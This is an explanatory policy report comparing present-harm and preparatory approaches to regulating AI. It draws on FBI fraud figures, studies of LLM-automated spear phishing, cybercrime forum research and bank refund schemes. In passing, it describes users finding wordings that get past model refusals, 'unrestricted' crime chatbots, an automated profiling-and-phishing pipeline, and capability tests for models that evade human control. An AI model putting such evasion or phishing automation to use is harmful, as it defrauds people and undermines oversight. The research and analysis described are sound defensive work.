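# Regulating AI against today's fraud and cybercrime, or in preparation for more powerful systems

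## What are the two approaches, and what do they disagree about?

Criminals already use artificial intelligence (AI) to clone voices, write convincing messages and break into computers. Later systems may be able to do much worse, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, though nobody can say with confidence how soon. The *present-harm approach* to regulation addresses the damage people already suffer, mostly through prosecution and through duties on those who use AI or whose services are used to commit the crimes. The *preparatory approach* puts duties on the developers of the most capable systems before severe harm has occurred, because its supporters expect capabilities to rise quickly.

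Two bills in the US Congress show the contrast. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act. It would raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, with maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years for offenders who used AI, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), from Lieu's office. Someone who cloned a voice to steal a pensioner's savings would risk a longer sentence, but the company whose software made the clone would have no new duty. The bill creates no agency and spends no money, according to the unofficial tracker Congress.wiki. It relies on deterrence, and when Lieu proposed an earlier version, he told FedScoop that higher penalties are one way to deter offenders.

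The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, takes the other approach, preparing for more powerful systems. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even before anyone had been harmed, those developers would have to keep assessing the safety of their models, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

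According to the latest reports, neither bill was close to passing. The fraud bill had not moved past introduction by mid-2026, and Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act in November. Both subjects will come before the Congress that convenes in January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

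The two approaches share some supporters. Lieu also plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization is known for warning of human extinction, has endorsed another fraud bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, in a statement published by Rep. Vern Buchanan's office.

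### Basic terms

*Cyber-enabled fraud* is the use of computers or phones to deceive people for money, such as through an investment scam or a call in a cloned voice. A *cyber-dependent crime* is one that could not exist without computers, such as breaking into a network or locking its files for ransom. *Marginal risk* is the harm AI adds beyond what would have happened with other tools. If a gang would have stolen the same sum with an ordinary phone call, the marginal risk from its voice-cloning software is zero.

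A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition for a statute, so they pick a *threshold*, a measured level of computation, revenue or capability at which a duty begins. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a tenth of that, 10^25, for general-purpose models with what it calls systemic risk (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In US frontier laws and bills, *catastrophic risk* means roughly a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it.

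Lawyers call a measure *ex ante* if it applies before harm (testing, licensing, audits) and *ex post* if it applies afterwards (prosecution, lawsuits, compensation). *Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law.

### Which harm, at what point, and how strictly

People often describe AI policy as "cautious" or "aggressive". These words are ambiguous, because a cautious legislator may be wary of AI or wary of regulating it. Each word also covers three choices that a legislator can make separately.

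AI rules differ in three ways. The first is whether they target present harm or possible future harm. The second is the point at which they apply. A *use rule* governs what people or firms do with an AI system, while a *development rule* governs how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases it. The third is how strict they are. The lightest rules only require developers to publish information. For example, a California law of September 2025 requires developers of highly advanced models to issue transparency and safety reports, according to The Daily Upside. Incident reporting, outside audits and emergency powers are stricter. Under licensing, a developer needs permission to release a model, or perhaps even to train one. A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further still. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced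 development until a new federal agency exists.

Rules against fraud can be very strict. Britain requires banks to refund customers whom scammers have tricked into sending money, which makes the bank pay for somebody else's crime. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, would expose platforms to liability of up to $750,000 per work and require them to monitor content, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Both measures target current harm, yet they demand more of companies than California's reporting duty, which is meant to prepare for more powerful systems.

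Development rules can also address present harms. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice-cloning companies to ask, among other things, whether they verify a person's consent before cloning a voice and whether they watermark the audio, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. A law requiring such safeguards would be a development rule against ordinary fraud. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would instead apply a use rule to a harm that has never happened, by imposing criminal penalties after the fact for deploying a model that destroys a civilian population.

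| Measure | Harm | Where it applies | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act (bill) | Present | Use, by the offender | Long sentences; no duty on anyone else |
| Bank refund duty | Present | The payment, whatever tool the scammer used | High: the bank pays for another's crime |
| Consent checks for voice cloning (a senator's questions) | Present | Development | None yet |
| California's 2025 frontier law | Prospective | Development | Low: published reports |
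| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Prospective | Development | Medium to high: audits, emergency orders |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Prospective | Development | Prohibition and pause |

People also disagree about whether states or the federal government should make the rules, which can make it hard to tell what they think the rules should cover. Utah's HB 286 would have placed light requirements on large developers, who would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The White House wants a single national standard, so it may have objected to a state making the law rather than to preparing for more powerful systems. The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, would leave fraud and deepfakes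 to the states and have the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The case for starting from present harm

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for this position at length. It invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of rules on developers, so its account of those costs deserves some suspicion, but its arguments still need an answer.

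In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) notes that legislators put no obligations on the protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email, and instead punished people who used them to break the law. Likewise, if someone attacks a neighbor with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict the making of hammers. He adds that the laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI, so a rule about model training would not change a fraudster's liability or directly protect consumers. Governments may, however, lack prosecutors who understand the technology and agencies that share what they know. Perault would accept new laws where evidence shows a risk and the benefits exceed the costs, including the burden on startups.

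Prosecutors have not waited for new AI penalties. *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (November 2026), from the Texas radio station WBAP, reported federal charges against three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate company executives. Charges are weaker evidence than a fall in fraud would be, but they support the claim that using AI does not give an offender immunity.

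The hammer analogy is more doubtful. Governments regulate how manufacturers make medicines and aircraft, because buyers cannot inspect them and mistakes can kill people. A hammer's maker also knows everything it can do, while the developer of a frontier model does not. Perault has shown that some technologies did well without rules on how they were developed, but someone still has to argue that frontier models are like them.

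a16z's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes beyond the slogan. It again puts punishing harmful uses first, and would have the Justice Department look for gaps in existing law, to be filled only where AI adds marginal risk. But it also suggests a federal office to test models for national-security capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. Congress would take the lead on model development, while states would police harmful use. Developers would have to disclose little, and nothing about danger: who built the model, when, for what uses, in which languages and on what terms. On computer crime, a16z argues that AI creates no net new risk because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That holds only if defenders gain as much as attackers, and as fast, and a16z offers no measurement of either.

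Governments without an investor's stake have taken a similar view. British ministers wrote in 2022 that they should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. In a March 2023 white paper, the government called specific action on large general models premature and a threat to innovation. But by February 2024 it expected that every country would eventually want binding rules on the most capable systems, as Ritchie and colleagues record. Those ministers, at least, had objected to acting too soon. *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a July 2026 a16z interview with the former Microsoft executive, renewed that objection, arguing that governments are rushing to regulate what they do not yet fully understand and that existing law may already cover many of the risks.

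### The case for preparing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers, is the early statement of the preparatory position. It covers highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The researchers wrote "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so this side has commercial interests too, and not every listed author endorsed every claim.

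Their argument rests on three problems. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly (they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this finding). Users also discover more abilities after release, by phrasing requests differently or connecting the model to other software, so no developer can test for everything.

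Safeguards also fail, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests but people keep finding wordings that get past the refusal. The last problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little, so far more people could misuse a leading model than could build one. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT.

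These points answer the hammer analogy. A use rule works best on users the state can identify beforehand, such as hospitals or banks. If a dangerous ability turns up unexpectedly and spreads quickly, it reaches criminals and hostile governments, whom regulators can hardly supervise. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to intervene during development as well as after release. They proposed safety standards, information for regulators, and a way to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to licensing. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute, and that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared. They also wanted governments to urgently address the risks of existing systems. Their critics replied that the proposed rules would concentrate power and divert effort to speculative dangers.

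Later versions differ mainly over who should do the checking. Ritchie, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a flexible British regulator for the most advanced development. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping technical detail out of the statute and for licensing independent organizations to judge each very large developer's safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would trust private assurers only if the government approved them and always kept the authority to act when they failed. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

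The legal research group LawAI added an argument that should appeal to people who dislike regulation, which is that a government without a prepared law will still act against developers in an emergency, but less predictably. Commenting in 2026 on a federal action against an AI company, LawAI observed that officials, apparently caught by surprise, had improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers never designed for such systems and without giving the company due process.

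### What the dispute turns on

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes prosecuting fraud, and even a16z would let the government test models for dangerous capabilities. The two sides disagree about whether developers should have binding duties before anyone has shown that their models add danger. Perault wants that evidence before imposing such duties, while Anderljung and colleagues think it may arrive only once a model is in circulation.

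The disagreement is partly factual. Waiting does little harm if tests can reveal a dangerous ability in good time and legislatures can then act within months, but it may do great harm if capability outruns legislation. Fiefia raised this concern about a proposed three-year freeze on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Much also depends on whether offenders can be punished. Hassan's letters describe global criminal networks, and a longer American sentence does little to deter someone whom no American court will ever try. The marginal risk matters to both approaches, since a fraud law aimed at AI is as hard to justify as a frontier law if AI adds little to the crime. The preparatory approach also needs evidence that its duties would prevent harm at a cost smaller developers can bear.

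Even if both sides agreed on all of that, they would still disagree about values. Fraud victims are numerous and identifiable, and their losses are certain. The victims of a catastrophe are hypothetical, but there could be far more of them. An official with one budget has to decide how much of the protection owed to fraud victims to give up for a small and disputed reduction in the chance of disaster. The official also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, and so which mistake to risk. A legislature can repeal a needless rule, although the firms it kept out of the market may never appear, whereas no repeal can undo deaths that an earlier rule would have prevented.

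## How much harm do AI fraud and AI-assisted cybercrime cause now?

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has so far published one year of figures on crime involving AI, in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI classed 22,364 of those complaints (about 2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million (about 4.3% of the total).

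The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Roughly two-thirds of that gap comes from the type of crime, so it does not mean that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. Investment scams cost victims far more than most other crimes do, and they make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams, the average loss was about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. Among all other complaints, it was about $14,500 in those related to AI and $13,100 overall.

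| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
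| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a company's accounts to redirect its payments. Many stories about cloned executives involve this crime, but victims linked only 1% of its losses to AI. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type leaves about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints and $95 million of the AI-related losses unassigned. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI fraud does not seem to affect older people much more heavily than other fraud does.

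Victims mentioned AI in only 130 complaints about cyber-dependent crime, which includes ransomware, other malicious software, data breaches and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). These complaints reported losses of about $6 million. But a company hit by ransomware can rarely know whether the attacker used AI to help with the code. The FBI also warns that its total for ransomware losses is artificially low, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

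Some of the harm has little to do with money. The AI-related complaints include 1,764 about extortion and 763 about harassment or stalking, and losses in both groups were small. The FBI marked 214 of the AI-related complaints as involving crimes against children.

### Why the count could be too low or too high

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so its count of these complaints depends on what victims notice and choose to report.

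The figure could easily be too low. Someone who receives a fluent message from a stranger has no reason to think a chatbot wrote it. Many victims also never complain. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish sexual images, and the FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from reporting it.

The FBI's figure could also be too high. A person who put money into a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammers had used none. That might be one reason investment scams dominate the AI figures, though the FBI does not publish enough detail to check.

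The FBI leans towards the view that AI-related losses are undercounted. AI-related investment losses came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI takes this gap as a demonstration that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That doesn't follow, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

A perfect count of scams that used AI would still not establish the marginal risk, because some of those scams would have succeeded without it. The largest category, cryptocurrency investment scams, uses methods that people can carry out without AI. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. The scammers make contact by text message or on a dating app, build trust slowly, steer the victim to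 a fake trading platform that shows false profits, and demand "taxes" when the victim tries to withdraw the money.

Suppose one of these groups replaces half of its typists with a chatbot and steals the same amount as before. AI has played a part in the thefts but has not increased victims' losses. If the group instead keeps all its typists and adds a chatbot, reaching twice as many people and stealing twice as much, half of the total loss is due to AI. Victims would file the same kind of complaint in both cases.

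Sometimes AI's contribution is easier to see. According to the consulting firm Deloitte, an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent $25 million to criminals in January 2024 after a video call in which her chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes (synthetic likenesses of real people). *Trust under Pressure*, a Deloitte marketing presentation, describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the victim had been skeptical and had asked for the call. If so, an ordinary email would probably have failed, and most or all of the loss was due to AI. But one dramatic case doesn't show how much AI typically adds to fraud losses.

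Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, growth of 64% and then 49%. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in the three years since, losses have grown by between 21% and 33% a year. Fraud was growing at least as fast before tools like it were widely available, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase since 2022 to them. This comparison is rough, and AI could still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed further without it.

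### Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion

People in this debate often cite figures much larger than the FBI's. The best known may be Deloitte's prediction that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video) could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte does not say explicitly whether the $12.3 billion covers all fraud or only fraud that used AI. It almost certainly covers all or nearly all fraud, because the FBI's total for every kind of internet crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion, and criminals are very unlikely to have used generative AI for nearly all of that in ChatGPT's first full year. But Deloitte's later presentation labels the yearly figures "GenAI-enabled fraud losses" and gives $21 billion for 2025. That forecast was very close to the FBI's 2025 total of $20.9 billion for all reported losses. Readers who rely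 on the label would take it as an estimate of AI fraud, for which the FBI recorded $893 million, less than a twentieth of Deloitte's figure.

The method matters more than the label. Deloitte gave each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics a score for its exposure to generative AI. It then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and the judgment of its own fraud specialists. So AI's effect is an assumption that went into the forecast, and nobody can cite the result as evidence of how large that effect is. (There is also a small arithmetical oddity. Deloitte gives the annual growth rate as 32%, which would lead to about $37 billion. Reaching $40 billion takes 34%.)

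In the forecast's aggressive scenario, losses from email fraud using generative AI reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. The FBI recorded $2.7 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2022 and just over $3 billion in 2025, of which victims linked $30 million to AI. To reach the forecast level, business email compromise losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years. The overall figure of $40 billion is less far-fetched, but total losses would have to grow by 38% a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with 26% in 2025.

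Deloitte has also made a more modest forecast, based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Deloitte estimates that losses from scams that trick victims into authorizing a payment could rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, half the rate in the other forecast. The company sells advice to banks and urges them to spend more on fighting fraud, so it has some interest in large numbers. Neither forecast is a good guide to how much victims lose because of AI today.

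### Experiments on AI-written phishing and synthetic voices

Researchers can run experiments that send some people a message written with AI and others a message written without it. Complaint figures don't allow this comparison. Most of this work concerns *phishing*, in which a fraudulent message lures the recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one person.

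*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment to compare the main types of phishing email. The researchers ran it on 7,741 people as part of a university's anti-phishing training. To personalize emails with AI, their software searched the web for each recipient's email address and read the first five results. One language model condensed these into a short profile, and another chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. Of the people who received a generic email, 3.9% clicked the link, and it made no difference whether a human or a model had written it. The click rate was 10.0% for emails personalized by AI and 24.2% for emails the researchers personalized by hand.

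The attacker's benefit here came from automating the research on each victim, which cost about three cents per email. AI writing alone gained the attacker nothing. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because they used only freely downloadable models on their own computers, without special tuning or access to sites that require a login.

The marginal risk from AI depends on what the same criminal would otherwise have done, which victims cannot know. At these click rates, a criminal who switches from generic emails to AI-personalized ones gets about 10 clicks per 100 recipients instead of about 4, so AI accounts for about 6 of the 10. A criminal who used to research and write each email by hand would see clicks fall from 24 to 10 per 100, and would profit from the switch only because AI makes it possible to send far more emails. A thousand AI-personalized emails would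 cost around $30 and bring in about 100 clicks.

A smaller study found no gap between AI and skilled humans. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for the control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for emails an AI produced with human help. The software's profiles of the participants were accurate in 88% of cases. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the mid-30s to the low 70s. The study therefore can't show that AI equals human experts, but it does show that automated emails worked far better than the control emails. The work first circulated in December 2024, so the models it tested are older than the publication date suggests.

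The two studies reach different conclusions about whether AI has caught up with a skilled human writer, though I would not expect click rates from such different settings to match. Both found that automated personalization works, but they did not measure losses. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and a bank or employer may still stop the fraud.

The evidence on voices is thinner. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 22 listeners on the openings of scam calls, some read by people and some by a commercial text-to-speech system. The listeners did worse than chance at telling which was which. But the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, all the voices were American men's, and nobody was asking the listeners for money. The experiment supports the claim that people can't reliably hear whether a stranger's voice is synthetic. It did not test the scam that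 worries legislators most, in which a parent hears what sounds like their own child, because the system produced generic voices rather than copies of particular people. The FBI recorded a little over $5 million in losses from such "distress" scams in 2025.

### What criminals use

Experiments show what a competent attacker could do with AI, but not whether criminals do it. Two studies of online forums where criminals talk to each other suggest that many have found less use for AI than the headlines imply.

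Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analyzed 97,895 discussion threads about AI from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic, read more than 3,000 closely, and later added material up to July 2026. The forum users were very interested in AI but had changed their business little. They used it mostly in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per victim or per page, such as filling junk websites with text to collect advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and keeping up conversations in romance scams.

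AI had done little to turn beginners into capable hackers. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts that worked better than what a chatbot gave them, while people who could program used AI as a time-saver, often in their legitimate jobs. Forum users found the chatbots sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, mostly disappointing, and people who said they had developed one of these admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without restrictions. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of forum users discovering new software vulnerabilities with AI. (What the most advanced models can do in skilled hands is a different question.)

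This changed somewhat in January 2026, when forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate firms did. They still used it mainly for ordinary software work. Newcomers complained that they lacked the expertise they needed, and users often announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then lamented that it made no money.

Hughes and colleagues also describe ways AI can reduce fraud. Some romance scammers believe they are losing victims to chatbot companions, and that the remaining victims have grown more suspicious of anything that looks automated. A few have gone back to slower, more personal work because it pays better. If the scammers are right, an estimate of AI's net effect would have to subtract the scams that no longer succeed. But the forums also carried advertisements for fake nude images of real women at a dollar a picture,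 a harm that is barely reflected in totals of financial losses.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine boards, written between February 2018 and January 2026, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions. They found matches in 0.30% of the material. The monthly number of matches rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but from almost nothing. The hacking board accounted for 62% of the matches. AI came up eight times on the boards about defrauding banks and laundering the proceeds.

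Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating the boards where users share knowledge. That is a strong word for a hacking board where about 1% of posts and comments mention it. But their method counts only mentions of AI, so it can miss people who use AI without discussing it. A fraudster who has ChatGPT polish every message, for example, has little reason to bring it up.

A larger weakness of both studies is that the groups that steal the most are probably not on these forums. Hughes and colleagues set out to study the ordinary cybercrime underground, not organized crime or states. They say their data offer little insight into deepfakes and voice cloning in corporate fraud, which seem to be the work of more professional operations. The FBI attributes its largest category of loss to organized groups in Southeast Asia, which have little need to seek advice on an English-language forum.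 The forum studies are therefore good evidence that AI has not produced a wave of capable amateurs, but poor evidence of how much of the $20.9 billion professionals stole with AI's help.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have another kind of evidence because they can see what users ask their models to do. All three publish accounts of misuse they have detected. But each company chooses which cases to make public, has a reputation to protect, and can miss offenders who disguise their purpose. Companies also cannot observe open-weight models running on other people's computers. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users turned to such models as the major chatbots became harder to trick, even though the results were worse. Company reports can therefore show that a type of misuse occurs, but not how common it is or what it costs.

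### What would settle AI's share

The missing figures are the share of fraud in which offenders used AI and how much smaller the losses would have been without it.

The FBI could use ordinary investigative work to measure AI's role in reported crimes, rather than rely on victims' impressions. It could draw a random sample of complaints and examine the recordings, messages and seized devices behind them. It could also split its current label to count scammers who used AI separately from those who merely claimed to sell it. A survey of the general population would reach victims who never file a complaint. The FBI did not record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024, so identifying a trend will require several more years of figures based on an unchanged definition.

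The second is harder, since nobody can observe 2025 without AI. Researchers would need cases in which some criminals lost or gained access to a tool while others did not. For example, if a widely used voice-cloning service introduced strict identity checks, researchers could compare losses from phone scams with losses from scams that involve no voice. A fall in phone scam losses alone would be decent evidence that cloning had been adding to them, unless the criminals had moved to another service. Prices may also help. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what underground sellers charge for AI-made abusive images to measure how well the safeguards on mainstream models work. Researchers could do the same for cloned voices and fake identity documents. A falling price would show that the crime was getting easier to commit, well before the losses appeared in an annual report.

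## How do rules against AI fraud work, and have they reduced losses?

Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice from a video he posted online and uses it to call his grandmother in Ohio. The voice, crying, says he has caused a car crash and needs $8,000 for bail. Someone posing as a lawyer then tells her where to send it. She sends the money to a stranger's bank account that afternoon, and by the next morning it has left the country. American law forbids most of what the scammer did, but it usually requires only the criminals to pay her back. Britain, Singapore and Australia put more responsibility on the companies that carry the messages and transfer the money.

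### From the voice clone to the courtroom

The law does least to regulate the first step in a voice-cloning scam, the cloning itself. Senator Hassan's letters to voice-cloning companies did not legally require them to check for consent. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed making firms liable if they supply goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, someone will use for impersonation scams. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* instead proposes that courts presume the user responsible for what an AI tool produces on request, unless the fault clearly lies with the developer. How well that would deter fraud depends on how many fraudsters the state can catch, and a16z accepts that liability rules are "paper tigers" without enforcers who have money, staff and technical skill.

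The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A few weeks earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden had urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, and the FCC later fined the consultant behind it $6 million. The ruling helps because the authorities don't have to prove that a call cheated anyone. But the consultant was an American whom investigators could identify. Someone calling from abroad with a false number has much less to fear, and if he is already committing a serious fraud, a robocall penalty adds little to the punishment he risks. The ruling also doesn't apply to a scam that starts with an online advertisement in which a cloned celebrity recommends an investment.

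The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids people to pose as a government body or a business, and lets the agency sue for refunds and civil penalties. It would cover a caller who claimed to be from the woman's bank. It does not cover impersonating a private individual, such as a grandson, although the FTC proposed extending it that way. If the "lawyer" named a real law firm or court, he probably broke the current rule.

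Then the woman makes the payment. US law generally protects bank customers when a thief moves their money, for example with a stolen password. But she gave the instruction herself, so her bank would normally owe her nothing. The account that receives the $8,000 probably belongs to a *money mule*, someone who lends or sells an account to criminals. Transferring that money onward is money laundering, and a bank that hears about the fraud quickly enough can freeze what is left.

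If the police find the caller, prosecutors can charge him with wire fraud, which covers any scheme to cheat people of money through electronic communications across state or national borders. They must prove that he meant to deceive her, but not how he produced the voice. (Because it requires intent, fraud law is hard to apply when an AI agent does harm with no criminal user behind it.) Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act's maximum terms of 20 to 30 years would therefore change less than they seem to, and for many offenders the larger fines would matter more. To get the extra penalty, prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used AI.

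### Executive Order 14390

President Trump's Executive Order 14390, of 6 March 2026, concentrates on the organizations behind such calls. The text in the Federal Register, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), covers ransomware, phishing, impersonation and sextortion, and never mentions AI. It set three deadlines:

- By 5 May (60 days), departments had to review the operational, technical, diplomatic and regulatory tools they already had.
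- By 4 June (90 days), the Attorney General had to send the President a recommendation on a Victims Restoration Program, which would compensate victims from money the government seizes from the criminals.
- By 4 July (120 days), departments had to give the President an action plan that named the organizations running scam centers and proposed ways to dismantle them.

The plan also had to include a unit within the federal National Coordination Center to coordinate the agencies' work and use intelligence from private security firms. The State Department must press foreign governments to act against the scams, and countries that tolerate them could face sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties or cuts in aid.

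The order does not require anyone to publish the plan or the recommendation, so outsiders can infer little about what the departments delivered from the deadlines having passed. One visible step came in the first half of 2026, when the United States joined FRONTIER+, a network of police forces from 14 jurisdictions that share work on scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports this but does not connect it with the order. Prosecutors have also continued to bring cases, including the $129 million executive-impersonation case reported in November, but they were doing so before March.

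For the woman in Ohio, the restoration program matters most. The government has seized money that could fund it. In 2025, the Justice Department took about $15 billion in bitcoin from accounts allegedly linked to the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, according to The Record's *White House floats Victims Restoration Program for millions affected by cyber fraud*. That is about twice what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams that year. But the order only asks for a recommendation and gives victims no right to payment. Nicole Tisdale, a former National Security Council director, told The Record that comprehensive protection for victims would need legislation and lasting funding from Congress.

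According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the order imposes no direct regulatory obligations on banks, phone companies or online platforms, though they can expect more requests for information and help.

### Britain makes the banks pay

The other three countries have written rules for these companies, but on different principles.

| | Who pays the victim | Limit | Reported losses |
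|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each | £85,000 per claim | Down 21% by date of payment, but up 19% in 2025 by date of closing the claim |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | A bank or phone company that broke a set duty; otherwise the victim | Losses arising from the breach | S$1,112 million in 2024, S$913 million in 2025 |
| Australia, mostly from March 2027 | A bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties | Automatic refund proposed below A$3,000 | A$2.03 billion in 2024; no later figure can test the rule yet |

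In Britain, the Ohio woman's loss would be called *authorized push payment* (APP) fraud, because the victim authorizes the payment. If she lived in Leeds and had sent £8,000 through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant British transfers, her bank would normally have to refund her within five business days, minus up to £100. It couldn't deduct anything if she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself. The bank that held the mule's account would bear half the cost. Refunds are capped at £85,000. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, found that this cap covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. But banks can refuse to refund customers who took too little care, and they don't have to refund payments sent abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

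The biggest change was making the receiving bank pay half of each refund. Most large banks had already been refunding many of their own customers under a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code returned 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at other firms. Receiving banks, which held the mules' accounts, had generally paid nothing. Owing half the refund gave them a reason to look for suspicious accounts among their own customers.

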